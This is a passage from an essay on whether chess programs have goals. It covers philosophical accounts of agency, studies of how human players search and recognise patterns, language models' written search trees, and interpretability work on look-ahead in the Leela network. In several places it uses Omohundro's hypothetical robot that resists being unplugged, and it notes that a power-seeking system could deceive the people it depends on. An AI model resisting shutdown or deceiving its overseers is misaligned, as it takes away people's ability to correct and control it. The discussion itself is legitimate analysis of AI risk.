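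The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks this is too generous. He objects in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that calculating the results of possible actions is not enough to make those results the system's own reasons. The brain does something similar when it works out how to move a hand, using states that the person can't notice or reflect on, and we wouldn't say the person acts for those reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them. No chess program described so far can do this. MuZero can calculate that a move leads to a bad result and reject the move, but it can't consider whether winning is a good reason to play a move.

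Dung's standard fits how philosophers usually talk about human reasons, but it does little to help predict whether a system is dangerous. To resist being unplugged, Omohundro's chess robot needs to predict that a shutdown would mean winning fewer games. It doesn't need to reflect on whether that is a good reason to resist, and a robot that could reflect might be easier to persuade to allow the shutdown.

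### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A much older tradition explains an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. In the philosopher Donald Davidson's version, an agent's main reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards something with a belief (summarised in Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). This pair must both make sense of the action and cause it.

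The requirement of causation matters for chess programs because many of them play their first moves from a stored list of openings. Suppose a program's evaluation function would also have preferred the listed move. The high score makes sense of the move but didn't cause it, because the program never calculated the score. Once the list runs out, the program may choose a move because it scores best. On Davidson's view, only this later move has the score as its reason.

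In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List turns this tradition into a test for AI systems. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, while desires represent a target or rank possible states of affairs. To explain behaviour in these terms, we have to assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them against a goal, and chooses on that basis. For the agent to be in control, its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. This means that it would not have performed the action without the relevant state, and that with that state it would also perform the action in similar circumstances.

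A searching chess program fits this scheme closely. Its options are the legal moves, it evaluates them by search, and it plays the one with the highest score. The scores make the difference to what it does, since changing one can change its move. List mentions chess computers only as an example of narrow AI, but he allows that a system's agency can be of "a rich or narrow sort", and a chess program looks like an agent of a very narrow sort.

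List's test resembles Dennett's, but List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. This answers the worry that agency exists only in the observer's interpretation, and it means that further evidence could overturn a judgment that something is an agent. If we predicted a program's moves by ascribing a plan to it, then found that it was reading them from a list, List could say that we had been wrong about the program, while Dennett would find it harder to say so if the predictions kept working.

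List rejects the objection that "belief" and "desire" refer to nothing in a program because it contains only electrical signals and arithmetic, replying that the same could be said of a brain. We explain a committee member's raised arm by citing the intention to vote yes, because the arm would have gone up under many slightly different arrangements of neurons, but not without the intention. Similarly, thousands of different calculations could lead a chess program to the same capture, and "it wins a rook" describes what they have in common. A harder objection is that AlphaZero's value head combines belief and desire in one number, so no separate state plays either role when the program compares moves. List can reply that the desire is in the values the code assigns to wins, draws and losses, but this places it outside the network.

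Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people have intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An intention settles a question so that the person can stop deliberating about it. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday doesn't keep comparing Boston with Chicago. They do have to work out how to get to the airport, and they can't plan to have lunch elsewhere that day. People need intentions partly because they don't have time to reconsider everything, and partly because other people rely on what they have decided.

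Most chess programs plan, but they have no intentions in this sense. A search usually produces a whole line of play, such as a rook check, the opponent's best reply, and a knight move that wins the queen. The program plays the rook check, waits for the reply, and searches again. It may keep some of its earlier calculations to save time, but it isn't committed to the knight move. If the new search finds a move that scores 0.01 higher, the program plays that instead.

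Commitment would have kept the network from switching between checkmates. A person who saw two ways to force checkmate would pick one and carry it out. But a program can get the same steadiness from its scores, as Samuel discovered. Suppose one checkmate is three moves away, another is four, and a win loses 1% of its value for each move it takes. The checkmates then score 0.970 and 0.961. After the program plays the first move of the shorter one, that checkmate is two moves away and scores 0.980, while the other still scores at most about 0.961. When the program recalculates the scores, it therefore continues with the shorter checkmate, and it will finish it without having any intention to do so.

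Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that human action over long periods also reduces to a series of short-term decisions. On that view, someone who spends half a day assembling furniture repeatedly judges that fitting the next screw is the best thing to do. Bratman's supporters can answer that people often carry on when a fresh comparison would favour stopping, and that this is what having decided amounts to. Whichever view is right about people, a program's lack of intentions should not reassure us. Even without intentions, Omohundro's robot could work out from scratch every second that staying switched on wins more games, and get the same answer every time.

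### A stake in the outcome

Enactivists, who explain minds by the way living things maintain themselves, think the accounts so far leave out the most important requirement, which is that outcomes must be good or bad for the agent itself. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, so finding food is good for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks. Nothing happens to a chess program when it loses, and winning counts as success only because people made the rules and care about the result.

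Fourie gives the most widely used version of the view, which has three conditions. The system must set its own boundary, as a cell does by building its membrane, instead of having an observer decide where it ends. It must have norms that come from what it needs to keep existing. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

A chess program does badly on all three. Its programmers decide whether the opening list and the endgame tables are part of the program or separate files. No position on the board is good or bad for its survival, and a program that loses every game can run for as long as one that wins them. It influences what happens next in the game, but it moves only when called, and it does nothing to regulate its power supply or its memory. Learning to play well does not help, because the program's existence does not depend on the results of its games. If engineers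 delete weak versions and keep strong ones, the engineers are maintaining the program.

Dung objects that an account of agency should not assume from the start that only living things can be agents. He wants the account to be neutral about a system's origin and material. Otherwise an AI system that did everything a human being does, with the same functional organisation, would fail to count as an agent just because it was made of silicon. An enactivist can reply that the three conditions don't mention cells or carbon, so a machine that built and repaired itself could meet them. This reply makes the view less arbitrary, but it also means the verdict on chess programs doesn't extend to every possible machine.

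For an enactivist, an organism has goals because it has to keep itself alive. Arguments about dangerous AI put the goal first. Omohundro's robot keeps itself running because it has a goal, and it may have no needs of its own. Even if an enactivist is right that the robot has no stake of its own, it would be just as dangerous to an engineer who came to unplug it.

### Profiles instead of a verdict

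Given such different results, we might ask in what respects a chess program is an agent instead of whether it is one. Dung proposes five dimensions of agency. Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, is aiming for certain states in many situations, as a chess engine does. Autonomy is acting without a prompt and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help. Planning covers long-term plans and a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. Intentionality is acting for reasons in his demanding sense.

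An old-fashioned engine scores above zero only on goal-directedness, and perhaps on efficacy if changes to a virtual board count. AlphaZero also scores on learning and planning. For Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, AlphaZero ranks above a hand-written engine but not above a bacterium, because the bacterium doesn't plan but does start moving by itself and act directly on the physical world.

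Dung also links the dimensions to the risk that an AI system will seek power. A system without goals won't seek power systematically, and one that can't plan far ahead is unlikely to succeed. If a system relies on people to carry out its actions, they can stop helping once they notice what it is doing. But low efficacy protects only partly, because a system could deceive those people or find ways to need them less.

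In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton divide agency into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. In their account, a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, ranks low on these capacities but still has some claim to being an agent. The same is true of a robot vacuum cleaner, which maps a room and responds to dust, while a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any claim. AlphaZero ranks much higher than the vacuum cleaner on expectation and learning, and Chai and Railton link its strength to its freedom to learn from its own play. They note that people still set the goals of most AI systems, but they don't think agency requires people to set the goals, since animals form and change their own.

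Other recent work still defines agency by a single essential property. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies this property as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions. Any chess program that searches has this ability, because it works out what would follow from moves it will never play. A policy network that only recognises good moves lacks it. This account comes closer than any of the others to making search itself the mark of an agent. However, it sets no condition on what the models are used for, so a program that explored every line and then moved at random might qualify.

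Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency, because it can own property and make contracts. An AI system with legal agency of its own would be individual, legal and non-human, a combination Fourie calls controversial. The typology's purpose is to decide who is answerable when an AI system does something nobody told it to do. Whether the system has a goal is a separate question. A court could hold a company responsible for its chess program without deciding whether the program has a goal, and could decline to hold Omohundro's robot responsible even if its goal was to win.

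### What each account requires of a goal

The table compares the accounts using the five requirements from Omohundro's argument. "Yes" means that any system that qualifies as an agent under that account must meet the requirement, and "open" means that such a system might not meet it.

| Account | Control of action | Sensitivity to outcomes | Content about the world | Open choice of means | Persistence |
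|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: predictable by beliefs and desires | open | yes, where predictions hold | open | open | yes, where predictions hold |
| Dretske and Butlin: the right learning history | partly | partly | partly | open | partly |
| Davidson and List: beliefs and desires as causes | yes | yes | open | open | open |
| Bratman: intentions as well | yes | yes | open | open | yes |
| Enactivists: a living system with a stake | open | yes | yes | open | yes |

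Dennett's account does not require a represented goal to control the agent's actions. We can successfully predict a chess program's moves by treating it as wanting to bring its queen out early, even if it represents no such aim. Enactivist accounts don't require this control either, because a bacterium can look after itself without representing survival. Davidson and List do require it, since they hold that an agent's beliefs and desires must cause its actions.

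The verdict on the learning accounts is so often "partly" because they depend on how a system came to behave as it does. Rewards must have shaped the system's outputs, but once training has stopped, a Q-learning system can keep applying stored scores after the outcome they represented has changed. Its learning must also have covered whole episodes, but an episode can be as short as one game. Dretske requires internal states to track something in the environment, which for DQN means a picture on a screen.

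Only the enactivist account guarantees that what is at stake for an agent is in the real world, because it ties agency to an organism's survival. Under the other accounts, this depends on the case. An account that requires only beliefs, for example, does not distinguish the belief that a capture wins a rook from the belief that an engineer is walking towards the plug.

None of these accounts requires an agent to have an open-ended choice of means. List requires alternatives, but two legal moves are enough. Dung's efficacy measures how far a system can affect the physical world without help. A robot arm that moved the pieces on a wooden board would give a chess program more efficacy, but the program would still choose from the same few thousand moves as an engine on a laptop. A human who could communicate only by naming legal chess moves would be an agent on all of these accounts, but would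 have fewer ways to do harm than a program that can run commands on a computer, whether or not that program counts as an agent.

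## How much chess players search and how much they recognise

A person playing in a chess tournament usually wants to win, and any plausible account of agency has to allow for that. Chess players therefore provide a test of the idea that having a goal consists in searching for ways to reach it. If that idea were right, players would search a lot, and a player who searched less would have less of a goal. In the 1940s, psychologists began measuring how much players search, and for decades they argued about whether strong players search more than weak ones or mainly recognise more patterns.

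### De Groot's players think aloud

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players, including several of the best in the world, a position from the middle of a game. He asked them to find White's best move without touching the pieces and to say their thoughts aloud. From his notes he worked out which moves each player had considered and how far ahead each line went.

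*Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) lists the results for the position de Groot used most. Five grandmasters considered 35 positions on average, and five experts, who were strong players but well below that level, considered 31. The longest line each player examined averaged 6.8 plies (moves by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Yet the grandmasters chose far better moves, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one, while the experts averaged 2.6. The grandmasters were also quicker, taking 9.6 minutes against 12.8. De Groot concluded that the best players owe their advantage to what they see in a position almost at once rather than to searching more.

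### Chunks and templates

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to set it up again from memory. The master did much better than the others when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded from this, and from how the players grouped the pieces as they put them down, that experts remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks.

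Some chunks also bring a good move to mind. For example, a player who recognises an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file to defend it, knows that a knight often belongs on the square in front of it. This recognition does roughly what the policy output does for AlphaZero. Estimates of how many chunks a master knows range from 10,000 to 300,000, but they are rough because they come from computer simulations of the memory task.

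Gobet and Simon later revised the theory. Chase and Simon had put the largest chunks at six or seven pieces, partly because their players could only hold so many pieces in one hand. When players set up positions on a computer, the chunks of masters and grandmasters reached as many as seventeen pieces on average. In the revised theory, a chunk that recurs often grows into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for details that vary, such as where a particular bishop stands. A template also gives the player access to plans and, much like a value head, to a judgement of who is better.

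This knowledge is quite specific. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes an experiment in which players remembered positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from openings they specialised in. The difference was equivalent to about 200 rating points, so a grandmaster would play only at master level outside familiar openings.

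### Holding's case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought these theories understated the role of search. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he argued that de Groot had tested too few players, and that even the weaker ones were too good for a difference to show. Neil Charness had since tested weaker players and found that average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. Holding and Robert Reynolds had also run an experiment with random positions. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones, but they were still better at finding a good move. Holding reasoned that if recognition explained their skill, they should have had no advantage in these positions.

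Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while searching. A player imagines a move, recognises something in the resulting position, and so thinks of the next move. A random position can turn into a more familiar one after a few such moves, so a memory test on the starting position shows little about what players recognise later in the search. They add that Chase and Simon never denied that masters search, and had described a master choosing a move as "engaged in a forward search", with chunks proposing the moves to look at. Holding's own theory left it unclear how a player decides which moves are worth searching.

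The reply is convincing about what Chase and Simon claimed, but it makes the theory harder to test. If recognition helps at every step, strong players might search deeper because moves come to mind more easily, or search less because they can judge a position without going further. Gobet accepts both effects and uses them to explain an odd result from Pertti Saariluoma. Given ten minutes for a tactical position, Saariluoma's masters looked at 52 positions and reached an average depth of 5.1 moves, while his international master and grandmaster looked at 23 and averaged 3.6. Perhaps players first learn which moves to try and later learn to judge the resulting positions, which lets them stop sooner. This is plausible, but the theory needs other evidence because it can explain both more search and less.

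### Running de Groot's experiment again

In 1986 Gobet gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, with up to 30 minutes to choose a move. He left out three others who already knew the position. The table compares the averages with de Groot's, with depth in plies.

| Group | Quality of move (0–5) | Positions considered | Average depth | Deepest line | First moves considered |
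|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 4.8 | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| De Groot's experts | 2.6 | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Swiss masters | 4.6 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Swiss experts | 3.3 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Swiss class A | 2.3 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Swiss class B | 2.5 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

Holding was right about average depth, which rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. But players at different levels did not differ reliably in how many positions they considered or in the depth of their deepest line. A class A player searched the deepest line, at 23 plies, apparently because he couldn't judge the positions he was imagining until he reached a very simple endgame. The masters considered the fewest first moves and tended to re-examine the same move immediately, as we would expect if they knew early on which moves mattered.

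Players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of their chosen moves, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for the depth and amount of search. Something besides search was therefore helping the stronger players. Recognition is the obvious candidate, although the experiment didn't measure it directly.

One player's transcript shows how search can fail without recognition. This expert thought for 13 minutes, considered 52 positions and searched up to nine plies ahead. He twice considered starting with a knight capture on a central square. The winning move was to capture on that square with a bishop, but he never considered it as a first move, so searching further from the moves he did consider would not have found it. He chose a modest pawn move that scored 1 out of 5.

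Players need recognition in order to search at all. With 30 legal moves in each position, a full search five plies deep would cover 30⁵, or about 24 million, positions. The Swiss masters reached an average depth of five plies after considering 58 positions.

The differences in search were small partly because of the position, which may have been too easy for masters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used much more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and considered many more positions. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. When the same players had at most ten seconds to decide, they behaved as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players switch between search and recognition depending on the task, and that earlier studies had vastly underestimated how much experts can search.

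Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, used de Groot's method, asking six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players to think aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and all the players searched substantially faster than those in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusion. The study had only 22 players and two positions, so it is better evidence that recognition still matters than that search is unimportant.

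### Working out depth from the moves alone

People who think aloud may leave out thoughts that pass too quickly to put into words. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) instead uses players' moves to infer how far ahead they look. In the game it studies, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can play it well just by remembering positions, but it is simple enough to model.

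Their model of a player has the same parts as a chess program. Its evaluation function scores a position on five features: how close the pieces are to the centre, two kinds of pairs that could still become four in a row, threes with an empty fourth square, and completed fours. It weights and adds up these features, subtracts the opponent's total and adds random noise. Before each move, the model randomly ignores some of the features on the board, so it can miss an obvious win, as people do.

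The search always extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first and finds three replies for White, which leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the 0.3, so the first move's value falls to 0.3 and the model expands the second move next. It also prunes replies that are much worse for White than the best one, so a pruning threshold of 3 would remove the replies worth 4.8 and 5.2. After each step, the model has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the move with the highest value.

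Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters to each person's moves. These moves are evidence of how far ahead the person plans, because some available moves look good at first but turn out badly several moves later. A model that searches longer will better match someone who reliably avoids such moves. The most important parameter is the chance of stopping at each step. At 5% the model takes about 20 steps on average, and at 1% about 100. The team then ran each fitted model on 5,482 positions from real games and took the average length of its best line as the person's planning depth.

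The fitted models predicted 41% of moves that were not used to fit them. The squares they searched also resembled the squares that ten players with eye trackers looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. Tree search and the overlooking of features were both essential for predicting people's choices.

Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 rating points. The team attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Their evaluation function didn't improve, presumably because people understood from the start that three in a row is better than two. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, who began with worse judgement, all three improved.

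Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The study also supports the view that recognition helps search. Nineteen people who had completed the five sessions and nineteen newcomers looked at positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them from memory. In one position, 84% of the experienced players correctly placed a three in a row, compared with 42% of the newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing such features more clearly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

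The estimated depths of four to six plies are less certain than the finding that depth increases with practice. They are higher than players' accounts suggest, partly because the model stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates are lower but still increase with practice.

The goal is the same in all of these models, whether they describe a novice or an expert. Once the search registers a finished game, it scores a win for Black as +10,000 and a win for White as −10,000. The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win and measured how far ahead they looked, so a difference in depth between two people can't show that one wanted to win more.

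### Thinking longer where it pays

Players also have to decide how long to search. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied this in about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position they ran Stockfish once at a depth of one and once at a depth of fifteen. The benefit of thinking was

chance of winning after the deep search's move − chance of winning after the shallow search's move,

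with the deep search supplying both chances. If a tempting queen move leaves a player with a 50% chance and the best move gives 90%, thinking is worth 0.4. If both searches choose the same move, it is worth nothing.

Players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was greater. In ten-minute games they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero, and in one-minute games about 0.67 seconds longer. The effect was modestly stronger among better players. Players can't know the benefit before they think, and an estimate that allowed for this uncertainty matched their times even better. They also thought longer when a deep search would have confirmed their first choice but they couldn't be sure of that.

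Thinking longer where it helps more seems closer to a sign of having a goal than search depth is, because the player uses thinking itself as a means of winning. But Russek and colleagues leave open whether people estimate the benefit of thinking longer or follow habits that have much the same result. Chess engines also divide up their time, using rules that programmers write.

### Aiming at a win one move ahead

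Most of this research is about people who have practised a game. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested over 1,000 people on 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, almost all new to them. The boards and rules varied, and in one game the second player could place two pieces on the first turn.

Their model of a beginner looks only one move ahead. It scores each available move by how much it advances the player's own row and blocks the opponent's, then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. It estimates whether a game is fair by simulating about six plays of it between two such players and checking who wins. These estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in the judgements of 238 people who had never played the games. A version that searched about five plies deep, based on the four-in-a-row model, accounted for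 65%, and one that moved at random accounted for 47%. Removing the model's preference for moves that advance the player's goal also made the fit worse.

The results were similar when 302 people played 40 of the games, plus tic-tac-toe, against each other. The one-step model predicted their 9,892 moves better than the deep or random version and was the best single explanation in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some games where completing a row loses, like Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe. Towards the end of games, when fewer moves were left, deeper versions did about as well as the one-step model.

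Beginners therefore played as if they were trying to win, while hardly looking ahead. This is consistent with the four-in-a-row study, because its participants spent whole sessions on one game and its model probably overstates how far they looked ahead. Like TD-Gammon, the beginners still searched one move deep. But the model of their play had to include the goal of winning to predict their moves, and its predictions got worse when it searched deeper.

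### Language models that write out a search and ignore most of it

Language models can write out their reasoning before they move, which makes their search visible, unlike a person's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models, most of them from 2025, play 1,404 games of the same four-in-a-row. The full reasoning was available for 14 of them, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Another model, GPT-5, turned each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered. A person checked 140 of these trees and found that three quarters were exactly right and that the typical error in the rest was a single move.

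The deepest line in the models' search trees averaged 1.8 plies, and no model averaged more than 3.5. Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The gain came from considering more first moves, and depth made no difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for that.

They then asked which rule best predicted a model's move from its own tree. Each rule used the same kind of evaluation function as the four-in-a-row study, but gave a different weight, *γ*, to what came later:

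value of a move = (1 − *γ*) × score straight after it + *γ* × score after the opponent's best reply.

In a deeper tree, the rule repeats this calculation from the end of each line back to the first move. Suppose move A scores 2 straight away but −3 after the best reply, while move B scores 1 straight away and 0 after the best reply.

| Weight on later moves | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
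|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 0 (short-sighted) | 2 | 1 | A |
| *γ* = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| *γ* = 1 (full tree) | −3 | 0 | B |

A player who uses the search will choose B, but the language models mostly chose like a player who prefers A. The short-sighted rule predicted moves better than the full tree for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them predicted the move, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. When the researchers let the weight vary, it came out near zero for every model. With a more general set of features, it was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have made some use of later moves. But when people played the same game, a model with tree search had predicted their moves better than one without.

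Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. In every test they deleted the paragraphs announcing the decision, which by itself changed at most 2% of moves. When they also deleted everything else about the chosen move, the three models changed 32%, 39% and 60% of their moves. When they put back only the paragraphs that mentioned no move beyond the chosen one, the models changed between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies made hardly any further difference.

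The editing experiment shows that the written reasoning affects the move, but it is weaker evidence that the deeper lines don't. A model might follow a line for several moves, find that it works, and then write that the first move looks strong. Because that last sentence mentions only the first move, it would be put back with the shallow paragraphs, even though it reflects the result of the deeper search. The fitted rules don't depend on this editing, and they support the same conclusion. But they rely on written trees, which contain only the replies a model happened to mention and may leave out the best one.

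If the short-sighted rule is right, a model that writes out a page of moves and countermoves probably didn't plan its move. But the models may still have been trying to win. Their choices favoured building rows, and the models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more. People playing a new game for the first time are similar, since they also look one move ahead and play to win.

### Wanting to win away from the board

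Search depth and recognition don't measure how much a player wants to win. The class A player with the 23-ply line searched deeper than any of the masters, but that doesn't show that they wanted to win more. A grandmaster searches less deeply in simple positions and in fast games, without wanting to win any less. A parent who plays to win in tournaments can use the same knowledge, and as much search as they like, to lose to a young child without the child noticing.

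We know what players want mostly from what they do away from the board. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games from 2008 and found where a player first left the known opening moves in each. Stronger players followed known moves for longer, and the analysis suggests that a master has memorised about 100,000 of them. Chassy and Gobet call this knowledge compiled search, because it draws on decades of other people's analysis. A master who plays the first fifteen moves from memory uses stored answers, like a network that plays without searching. But the master learned those moves in order to win, and may have spent weeks at home looking for a new move that will lead a particular opponent into an unfamiliar position.

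Preparation like this shows much more about a player's goal than moves do. The player works towards a game that hasn't started, uses means that aren't moves in it, and cares about the result of a real event. Players can also want things other than winning. In the games that Collins and colleagues studied, people refused 59 of the 142 draws they were offered. They were more willing to play on when the game was fun, even if their expected winnings were slightly lower.

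Preparation also limits what we can conclude from the studies of play at the board. Finding a new opening move at home takes a lot of search, now usually with a chess engine's help. The studies show that someone can pursue a goal while searching very little at the moment of choice, but not that a player who had never searched could have this kind of goal.

A chess program with a list of openings can play the same fifteen moves as the master. But programmers chose the list, and they may have spent weeks on it because they wanted the program to win.

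## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing network

Researchers can read every number a neural network computes, change some of them and see whether its move changes. They have done this most thoroughly with the networks of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. When Leela plays as an engine, it runs a tree search around its network, but the experiments below mostly use the network without that search. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for each move, so any look-ahead it does must come from training.

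### How the network is built

Most of this work uses one Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. A language model's transformer processes small pieces of text called tokens, and Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square, called the square's activations, which every layer updates, partly through attention, which passes information between squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights) that sets how much information flows from one to the other.

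The policy head scores a move from the final activations of two squares, the piece's starting square and its destination. The value head uses all 64 squares to compute the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Both heads take their input from the same 15 layers, but neither receives the other's output.

The training games came from an earlier Leela network that played with tree search. As with AlphaZero, training pushed the policy head towards the search's visit counts and the value head towards the game's result. The policy head therefore had to produce in one step the answer that the search had reached by examining many positions. The network could get better at this by learning to look ahead or by learning a very large number of patterns.

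### Traces of the move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that the network represents moves it has not played yet. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line for both players. To find positions that are hard to solve at a glance, they discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network (390,000 weights) gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

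In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting Black's reply, the rook move is the third in the sequence. If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece lands on h4 until two moves later.

They tested this with activation patching, a causal intervention that changes a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's move probabilities. They ran the large network on both boards, then reran it on the original board with one square's activations in one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the winning move's probability fell, that square must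 have held information the move depended on.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. Both results follow from how the network is built. In the middle layers, however, the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. When Jenner and colleagues instead patched whichever of the other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, the log odds fell by only 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

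They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often had a large weight linking the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, but setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

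Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The team found 78 heads whose attention follows the movement pattern of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from h4, except along the link to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what a rook there would attack. In 60% of puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces made little difference.

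Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from a network's internal activity. Given the first move's landing square, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer on its own.

These results support each other, because the probe shows that the network contains the information and the interventions show that the network uses it. However, Jenner told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *38.3 – Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), that the interventions had no effect in some puzzles, even after filtering. Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always runs but often makes no difference, because simpler rules already give the right move.

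### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied look-ahead to later moves in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move (the player's third) affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. The evidence is weaker for the seventh move. In 2,200 seven-move puzzles, a probe identified that move's square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

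The size of the effects depended heavily on how the squares in a line relate to each other. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures a piece on the square it just moved to and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. The head seems to respond to this sequence whether the sequence starts the line or comes two moves later, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different distances rather than needing a separate rule for each. This head was more important in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in layer 12 was more active in the rest.

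Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line at a time, using 609 positions in which it gave two first moves a probability of about 50% each. Damaging the information about the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect the same from a player who is weighing two plans and finds a problem with one. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test with a similar result. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack, interfering with either one alone left the value head's forecast high, but interfering with both lowered it.

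*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* provides evidence for the same conclusion from a newer and stronger Leela network. The paper breaks the network's activity into features, such as "an opposing rook covers this square", and lists the hundred features that most affect each candidate move. Of all the features on the lists for the network's two preferred moves, 7% appeared on both. The share fell to under 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Separate features for separate moves would let a network examine several options in parallel, but we should expect some of this separation even in a network that never looks ahead, because the policy head reads different squares for different moves.

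### Is this search?

Jenner and colleagues call what they found look-ahead and avoid the word "search". Jenner explains why in a 2024 post with the same title as the paper. The experiments show that the network represents future moves along one good line and uses them to choose its first move, but not that it compares several lines, which search requires. A network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move it had not examined. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and Cruz's results make this more likely. But none of the experiments shows the network scoring each line and choosing the highest-scoring one.

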